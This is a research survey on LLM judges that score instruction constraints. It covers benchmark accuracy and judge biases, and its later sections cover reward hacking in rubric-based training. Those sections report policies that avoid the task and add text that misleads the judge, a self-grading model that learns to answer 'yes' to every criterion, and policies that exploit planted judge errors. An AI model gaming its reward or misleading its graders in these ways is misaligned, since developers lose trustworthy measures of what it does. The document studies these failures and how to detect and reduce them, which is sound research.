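*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,011 responses from 16 models to 842 instructions, each with about five constraints. Programs labeled the constraints that came with a checking script. For the rest, two people judged each response, and a third resolved their disagreements. The first two agreed on 92% of labels, with a kappa of 0.67. In the finished data, the responses follow 74.6% of the constraints. Other people then judged the same responses to provide a human baseline.

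| Judge | F1, followed | F1, violated | Violations caught (estimate) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 68% | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 60% | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 54% | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 37% | 0.395 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.865 | 0.455 | 36% | 0.356 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 17% | 0.181 |

The estimates come from the two F1 scores and the share of constraints that were followed. They are rough because the published scores are averages over instructions, while the calculation pools all verdicts. By the same calculation, people and all five judges accept 92% to 96% of the followed constraints, so they differ almost entirely in how many violations they catch. Kendall's tau, computed here over the responses to one instruction, falls as fewer violations are caught.

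QwQ-32B, the better of the two judges in the VerIF experiments, catches about a third of the violations here. Qwen2.5-72B catches about a sixth, and its F1 of 0.840 on followed constraints is no better than a judge would get by marking every constraint as followed.

People also missed nearly a third of the violations, so some of the judges' misses are probably cases where careful readers disagree. The judges also assessed the whole checklist in one pass, which may have made the task harder. Turning off GLM-4.6's reasoning lowered its tau from 0.422 to 0.284, while a majority vote over five samples raised it to 0.484.

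### Partly satisfied constraints

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) labels whether a response meets each constraint as yes, partial or no. The partial label would fit a condolence note that opens warmly but ends like a business email. The benchmark has 141 instructions and 653 constraints, with responses from a small Qwen model. Three annotators labeled the same tenth of the instructions and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88.

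The labels are 555 yes, 65 no and 33 partial, so always answering yes would be 85.0% accurate. Most of the judges did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning reached 82.8%, GPT-5.2 with reasoning 80.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate, 85.8%. The order changes under macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.64, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.31 for always answering yes. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge nearly matched Gemini in accuracy, at 85.3%, but its macro-F1 was only 0.53.

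The judges were good at recognizing satisfied constraints, worse at recognizing violations and worst at recognizing partial satisfaction. Most of them labeled partly satisfied constraints "yes" more often than "partial". This is a problem for Cole's proposal to use at least three grades, since judges assign the middle grade least reliably. The size of the problem is uncertain because there were only 33 partial cases.

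### Violations written on purpose

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long conversations, seems to contradict these results. To validate its judges, *SEQUOR* paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each wrote two answers for every pair, one told to satisfy the constraint and one told to violate it. The table shows how often four judges gave the intended verdict.

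| Judge | Answers meant to satisfy | Answers meant to violate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 87.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% |

Here the judges catch nearly every violation and make most of their mistakes on answers that meet the constraint. Part of the disagreement with IF-RewardBench arises because half of the answers in this test are violations and the table gives plain rates instead of F1 scores. If GPT-OSS-120B kept the same rates on a set with 75% of constraints met, the order would reverse, with an F1 of about 0.94 for met constraints and 0.85 for broken ones.

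An F1 of 0.85 would still be far above the 0.25 to 0.68 that judges reached on violations in IF-RewardBench. The kind of failure probably explains much of the remaining gap. A model told to break a word limit or a tone requirement can break it obviously, whereas a model that tries to comply often fails in only one sentence. Dash and colleagues' experiments with ordinary responses support this explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B accepted met constraints about as often as it does here but rejected only 71% of broken ones.

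The constraints also differ. Canaverde and colleagues had already removed subjective ones, such as "Write a creative response", by keeping a constraint only if three models agreed on the verdict in at least 70% of contexts. Three of the four judges in the table are those same models, and the fourth comes from one of their model families, so the remaining constraints are more likely to be ones that these judges agree on.

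Some of the judges' apparent mistakes on good answers may be correct rejections, because the model that wrote an answer can try to satisfy a constraint and fail. Ren and colleagues' pseudo-labels have the same problem, and Canaverde and colleagues inspected only a subset of the answers. But if GPT-OSS-120B does wrongly reject 11.7% of good answers, and its errors are independent, only 69% of responses that meet three constraints would pass all three checks.

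### Tone, roles and context

In IF-RewardBench, judges did best on numerical and format constraints and worst on style and "situation" constraints, such as playing an elderly person with failing memory. Style and situation also showed the largest gap between judges and people, so disagreement among people can't explain all of the difficulty. The comparison uses a correlation that corrects for how often each type of constraint is followed. Wen and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no verdicts may suit style and situation constraints poorly.

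In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about tone. They tested judges on 3,486 individual criteria from existing benchmarks, using ordinary model responses. The table shows the accuracy of four models from 2024 and 2025 on some types of criteria.

| Type of criterion | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and tone | 79.4 | 87.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
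| Role or persona | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 77.6 |
| General quality | 74.8 | 83.2 | 72.5 | 75.2 |
| Conditional logic | 78.0 | 84.8 | 71.8 | 80.9 |
| All types | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |

Judges struggle with roles in both benchmarks, but their accuracy on tone is about average in Pan and colleagues' benchmark, probably because of how the cases were chosen and labeled. Models supplied the labels, and a case stayed in the benchmark only if four judges eventually agreed on it or two stronger models did. This would remove many of the notes that some readers find warm and others don't. In a sample of 160 cases, people agreed with 85% of the labels. The human labels in IF-RewardBench are therefore better evidence about tone.

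Judges differed widely on the same benchmark's disputed cases. On its hard half, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on met criteria and accuracy on broken ones) of 56%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.1 reached 72% and Gemini 3 Pro 83%. o3 scored highest, at 85%, but its score may be inflated because it was one of the two models that set the labels.

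Judges also make errors on constraints that depend on context. In IF-RewardBench, they did worse when an instruction had several steps or different requirements for different cases, and when the user's request conflicted with the system prompt, which should take priority. For example, a system prompt may demand exactly one sentence and the user at least two. Without a checklist, most judges comparing pairs of responses to such prompts favored the one that obeyed the user. GLM-4.6's tau was −0.57, so it ranked the responses largely backwards. With a checklist, strong judges did about as well on system prompts as on ordinary requests, probably because the checklist already specified which instruction applied.

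### Verdicts that change for no good reason

A judge's verdict on tone shouldn't depend on whether the tone constraint comes first or third in the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested this by reversing the list of constraints, changing its formatting, or reordering the sections of the prompt. They also altered the responses by rephrasing sentences or rearranging independent parts, and kept only the 201 of 282 versions that people confirmed should receive the same labels as the originals. Both tests used a temperature of 0. To measure random variation, they ran the original prompt five times at a temperature of 1.

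| Judge | Prompt rearranged | Response altered | Two runs of the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 8.6% | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 6.2% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 5.7% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 2.9% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 6.3% | 3.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.5% | 4.5% | 18.1% |

The figures are the percentage of verdicts that changed. At a rate of 6%, if changes were independent, 27% of responses with five constraints would have at least one different verdict. For Claude Haiku 4.5, rearranging the prompt changed more than three times as many verdicts as running it again, so repeated sampling with one fixed prompt would understate how easily its verdicts change.

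Changes that affected correctness turned wrong verdicts into right ones about as often as the reverse. Reasoning improved macro-F1 for every judge tested with and without it, but didn't always make verdicts more stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 1.6% of its verdicts between two runs without reasoning and 7.4% with it. For several of the commercial judges, the least stable verdicts under rearranged prompts and altered responses were about whether a response stayed faithful to the material in the prompt.

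### Possible causes

#### Position

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of the score descriptions affects which score a judge chooses. They tested six open models and placed each score equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge would choose each of five positions 20% of the time. On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 28% of the time and Gemma-3-27B chose the last 31% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. Some bias remained when the judges had only two options, so yes-or-no verdicts can also be biased.

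The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a judge scored several qualities in one prompt, such as empathy and engagement in stories, moving a criterion changed its average score significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Xu and colleagues found that averaging scores over ten different orders improved agreement with people. Three orders gave about 70% of that improvement, while repeating one order ten times gave only 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

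#### The halo effect

The halo effect is a rating bias in which one good quality raises the scores for others. A judge that rates a note as warm might also rate it as formal. Asking about each constraint in a separate prompt should reduce this. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 with reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 82% when it judged criteria one at a time and 70% when it judged the whole checklist at once.

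That gap is probably overstated, because the benchmark includes only criteria on which four models had disagreed when judging whole checklists. The result also doesn't isolate the halo effect, since a judge with a long list may overlook an item.

The correlations between essay traits in *LLM Judges as Raters* are a more direct measure. They averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges, but they depend heavily on the statistical adjustment. Correlations for the same human raters were between 0 and 0.26 under one adjustment and between 0.36 and 0.59 under another, so the result doesn't show whether judges are more prone to the effect than people.

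#### Favoring their own responses

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often judges accepted broken constraints in their own responses and in those of unrelated models. On IFEval, 11 of 12 judges accepted them more often in their own responses, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Qwen3-235B was 30% more likely to accept a broken constraint when the response was its own.

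Self-preference was easier to see on HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would predict, and the small Gemma-3-4B gave itself nearly 11 more. Criteria about communication produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy. The reference labels for HealthBench came from a majority vote of five judges, not from humans. Llama judges showed no self-preference. On IFEval, a vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

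Hiding which model wrote a response does little to stop a judge from favoring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did, and concealing the names removed only about 8% of the bias. This bias matters most when a benchmark compares different models. In GRPO, an equal bonus for every response in a group cancels out, but a tendency to excuse the policy's failures does not, because it makes good and bad responses harder to tell apart.

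#### Length

Judges often give longer responses higher overall ratings, but there is less evidence that they do so when scoring a single soft constraint. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference correlates with output length, but this doesn't show that length causes it. In IF-RewardBench, the better response is the longer one in 49% of pairs, so a judge can't do well by favoring length. However, the benchmark doesn't measure how much length influences a judge's verdict on tone.

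### Newer judges

Most of these figures come from models released in 2025 or early 2026. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested three judges, each among the faster and cheaper models in its family, on yes-or-no criteria from HealthBench. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the majority of human raters 70% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 80% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76%.

On graded scales, the three judges were usually too strict. Human raters put 36% of their scores for essays by English learners in the top two of five levels, while no judge put more than about 4% of its scores there. On a set of chatbot replies, the judges' ratings were right 39% to 55% of the time, while giving every reply the same rating would have been right 60% of the time. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. Using more reasoning effort or more expensive models didn't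 change this pattern.

Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, such as how good an essay must be to earn the top level. They haven't tested whether showing the judges example essays for each level would help. Judges can be strict on these scales and still be lenient in IF-RewardBench, because a judge that rarely gives top marks can also miss the one sentence that breaks a constraint.

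## How training exploits errors in the scores

Benchmarks such as IF-RewardBench measure a judge's errors on a fixed set of responses. Training keeps changing the responses the judge scores, and it favors those with high scores, including ones the judge overrates. Reward hacking is a rise in the measured reward without an improvement in what the reward was meant to measure.

Suppose a policy writes three kinds of condolence note. Good notes make up 49% of its output, and the judge gives them 0.80. Bad notes make up 50% and get 0.20. The remaining 1% are also bad, but something in their wording makes the judge give them 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.5, the judge classifies 99% of the notes correctly.

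Now let training maximize the average score $r$ minus a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. If the penalty has weight $1/s$, the best policy is

$$\pi_s(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{s\,r(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. A larger $s$ means stronger optimization.

| $s$ | Good notes | Plainly bad notes | Overrated notes | Average score | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
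| 0 | 49% | 50% | 1% | 0.50 | 99% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.2% | 8% | 0.81 | 92% |
| 20 | 71% | 0% | 29% | 0.84 | 71% |
| 30 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 0.90 | 35% |

The judge is the same in every row. At first, training mostly removes the plainly bad notes, and quality improves. After that, the model can raise its score further only by writing more of the overrated notes.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce the ratings of gpt-oss-120b. They compared the judges on a fixed test, used them as rewards to train policies, and then had gpt-oss-120b rate the policies. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement.

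| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's rating of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, learned to reason without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |

Agreement on the fixed test didn't predict the outcome. With judges that didn't reason, using a larger judge only delayed the hacking, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it. When the researchers read roughly 100 responses from one of the highly rated policies, they found that it consistently avoided the task and added text that misled the judge.

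A reward can rise even when the responses don't improve. This can happen because the judge is wrong about whether a response meets a constraint, because the list of constraints omits something important, or because the rule that combines the scores lets a response make up for failing an essential constraint by meeting easy ones.

### Errors about a single constraint

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models then graded the same responses against the same criteria, so any difference in score came from the judges. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and measured the share that the whole panel rejected.

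| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On the untrained policy's medical responses, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted only about 10% of all criteria. The 65% figure covers only newly accepted criteria, but those are what the policy is learning to satisfy. The types of error hardly changed during training, but training made one common type more frequent: accepting a criterion when the response met only part of it.

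Policies start exploiting some errors much later in training than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known error in a judge by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words. They trained Qwen3-4B with one planted error at a time, on VerIF's instructions or on medical questions. The policy exploited the error in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

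Hacking began sooner when the feature was already more common in successful responses. On the instruction-following data, it began at step 116 for a feature slightly more common in successes than in failures, and at step 478 for a feature with about half the odds of appearing in a success. A plausible reason is that training reinforces good responses along with their harmless habits, and the bonus then becomes the main reason the feature spreads.

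On Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench, which scores responses with program checks, training without a planted error raised the score from 31.7% to 33.3%, while training with one lowered it to between 23.7% and 27.3%. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, two of the three policies that exploited a planted error scored higher than the policy trained without one.

### One model as writer and judge

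In Soft-SVeRL, Dash and colleagues had the model grade its own responses during training, which removes the need for a separate judge. Without safeguards, the model learned to answer "yes" to nearly every checklist question. Its measured reward rose while its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400.

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model writes response $y$ and $\rho(y)$ the grade it gives that response. A small update changes the average grade by approximately

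$$\sum_y \Delta\pi(y)\,\rho(y) \;+\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,\Delta\rho(y)$$

The first sum is the effect of writing different responses, and the second is the effect of grading the same responses differently. With a fixed judge, the second sum is zero. When one model both writes and grades the responses, it can raise its reward by grading more generously. It is also likely to overrate the kinds of response it writes most easily, because its writing and grading share the same biases.

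Poor judgment alone doesn't seem to explain the collapse, because training with the untrained policy as a separate judge left the IFEval score almost unchanged.

They then added four safeguards:

- Labeled examples train the model to grade correctly, using responses for which the right verdict is known.
- Replay adds the policy's own recent responses to the grading practice. The model's repeated votes supply the labels, and the method leaves out cases where the votes are too divided.
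- Repeated votes on each checklist question reduce the noise in the reward.
- A penalty lowers the rate of "yes" votes on questions with at least one "yes" vote, if the response as a whole failed.

With labeled examples, three votes per question and a strong penalty, the model reached 74.8% after 100 steps. A weaker penalty raised this to 75.6%, probably because the strong one also suppressed correct "yes" votes. Adding replay brought it to 76.3%, and using eight votes instead of three brought it to 77.0%.

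The best run gained 3.1 points, or about 17 of IFEval's 541 prompts. Training with a separate 20-billion-parameter judge added 8.5 points in 200 steps. The runs with safeguards lasted only 100 steps, compared with 400 for the run that collapsed, so the safeguards may only delay collapse.

### Requirements missing from the list

Suppose a checklist for a condolence note asks for a mention of the colleague's father, a shared memory and an offer of help. A note that does all this and then speculates about the cause of death gets full marks, even if the judge scores every item correctly.

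Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem in the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. A panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when comparing responses with the checklist, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when comparing them without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

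About 90% of the weight in these checklists rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to criteria that required the judge to check correctness or that prohibited something. Nobody can list every way a response could go wrong, though it is easy to list what it should include. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rebalancing the checklist would prevent the decline.

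### Easy criteria that outweigh an essential one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* finds a similar reversal and attributes it mainly to the weighted sum. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with checklists of about 30 criteria, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, like those rewarded in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. With a weighted sum as the reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

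The trained policy's answers were about four times as long. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

When the reward is a weighted sum, meeting a hard criterion adds as much as meeting an easy one of equal weight. Suppose the policy makes the right decision about emergency care 20% of the time and includes each of two simple reminders 90% of the time, with all three independent. With equal weights, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points adds 0.033 to the average reward. If the reward instead requires all three, raising the rate of correct decisions by 10 points adds $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.081$, while raising the rate of either reminder by the same amount adds only $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.018$.

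#### Grouping and failure clauses

ProRubric, the paper's proposed method, applies this idea within groups. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what to do next. It rewrites each group as one description, and the judge gives each description a single pass or fail. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the response fail the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The reward is the weighted sum of the groups' pass-or-fail results.

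Before training, the researchers tested the incentives by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions. The table gives the change in reward, in points out of 100. In the middle column, the criteria keep their original wording but the judge passes a group only if all its criteria hold.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
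| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The weighted sum awards points for names and barely falls when the key advice is removed. ProRubric's failure clauses penalize the needless test, but removing the key advice still lowers the score by only 2.2 points.

#### Controls

The next table shows what happened when the researchers trained with different rewards. Most trained results are averages over three runs.

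| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Weighted sum, one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
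| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One rating for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, one added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Length doesn't explain the fall, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. Neither does the choice of evaluation judge. Scores from GPT-5.6 Luna, a judge from another model family, were lower overall but also fell sharply, from 33.7 to 14.4. The strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, and weaker penalties didn't help.

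Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. This is good evidence that combining the criteria differently matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because grouping also has the judge assess whether a whole group holds instead of assessing each criterion. A cleaner test would keep a separate verdict on each criterion and multiply the verdicts in code.

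The list of criteria also seems to matter more than the paper's emphasis on aggregation suggests. The added criterion requires the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, much like the universal criterion in checklist feedback. Adding it to the weighted sum recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did. Combining it with ProRubric worked better than either change alone.

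ProRubric's appropriateness score of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. A high score in one of its groups can still offset a low score in another, and its answers are more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. Fine-tuning on example responses selected by rubric score did much better in medicine, with an appropriateness score of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric, but it did worse on other tests, including a medical exam.

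#### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The researchers compared domains by scoring 200 prompts from each on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding unnecessary material.

| Domain | Untrained score | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
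| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The trained writing policy did not collapse. In blind comparisons without a checklist, two judges almost always preferred it to the untrained one. Both also preferred the trained dialogue policy, despite its lower score in the table. In science, one judge nearly always chose the trained policy, and the other usually chose the untrained one.

This matters for soft constraints because writing is the domain closest to the condolence note. The researchers suggest that writing policies may work extra material into the text instead of appending it, but they do not establish the cause. A weighted sum may therefore do less harm to tone and style than the medical results suggest.

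### What program checks can't prevent

A response that breaks the rule can't pass a program that checks the rule correctly. A policy can exploit a bug in the program, but fixing the bug ends the exploit.

Program checks don't measure most of what makes a response good. Pyatkin and colleagues' policy passed its keyword and length checks without answering a question about flower prices. Benchmarks that use only such checks can't detect this failure. Yoon and colleagues point out that Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation platform, measures instruction following only by whether responses meet the constraints in IFBench.

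*IFDECORATOR* (2025) adds a judge that identifies the purpose of the instruction and decides whether the response fulfills it. The reward is 1 only if the response passes this judge, every program check and every judged criterion, so a policy can't make up for ignoring the request by meeting more constraints. It may still learn to mislead the judge.

### Detecting reward hacking

Criteria that aren't used in training are a good way to detect hacking. In the medical experiments, coverage alone would have made the weighted sum look like a success. But these criteria are no longer an independent test if a developer adds them to the reward. The researchers therefore don't count the added criterion as part of ProRubric, because its requirements are nearly the same as those in the physician criteria.

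A second judge can also reveal when a policy is exploiting the first judge's errors. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them every 20 steps. Sonnet costs 20 times as much, so grading every training response with it would be expensive. On medical questions, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness wouldn't explain why one score fell while the other rose.

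This method fails if the policy learns to mislead both judges, as Liu and colleagues found. Their highly rated policies were trained with judges that had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so the training and evaluation judges probably shared some weaknesses. But one of these policies also misled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. In GPT-4.1's comparisons on creative writing, the policy beat the baseline about 90% of the time, a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 achieved. Revising gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the problem didn't help. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the responses, so using a second judge doesn't replace having people read a sample.

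Training logs can help researchers decide which responses to read. Wang and colleagues planted errors and built an agent that looks for hacking by comparing early and late responses, without knowing which error was planted. The best version of the agent located the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. Real judges have many errors at once, which would make the task harder.

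### Reducing reward hacking

The simplest response is to stop training when an independent score peaks. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop that doesn't require another judge. They put the checklist in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the same responses were without the checklist. As the policy learns to satisfy the checklist, this gap should shrink. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

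Yang and colleagues randomly remove some of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no shortcut raises the reward every time. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison within a GRPO group fair. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, removing about half the criteria raised the average score Sonnet gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine.

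Near-duplicate criteria weaken this method. If two criteria test the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together improved the results further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses lowered the medical score to 27.0%, below the score from ordinary training.

Removing criteria mostly slows the decline in scores during training. The peak scores were similar with and without removal, at 31.5% and 31.2% in medicine and 69.8% and 67.5% in science. A developer who stopped training at the peak would get most of the benefit without changing the reward.

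The checklist itself can also be improved. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in it before training begins, which could complement these methods.

Another approach is to keep training the judge on the policy's latest responses, so that it learns from the cases it now has to score. There is little evidence so far that this helps. In Soft-SVeRL, replay added only 0.7 points, or about four prompts. Its labels came from the model's own votes, so any error on which the votes agreed became a training label. The labeled examples were independent of those votes but came from a fixed set. Fresh human labels on the policy's highest-scoring responses would target the errors that training exploits, but people would have to keep labeling as the policy changed.
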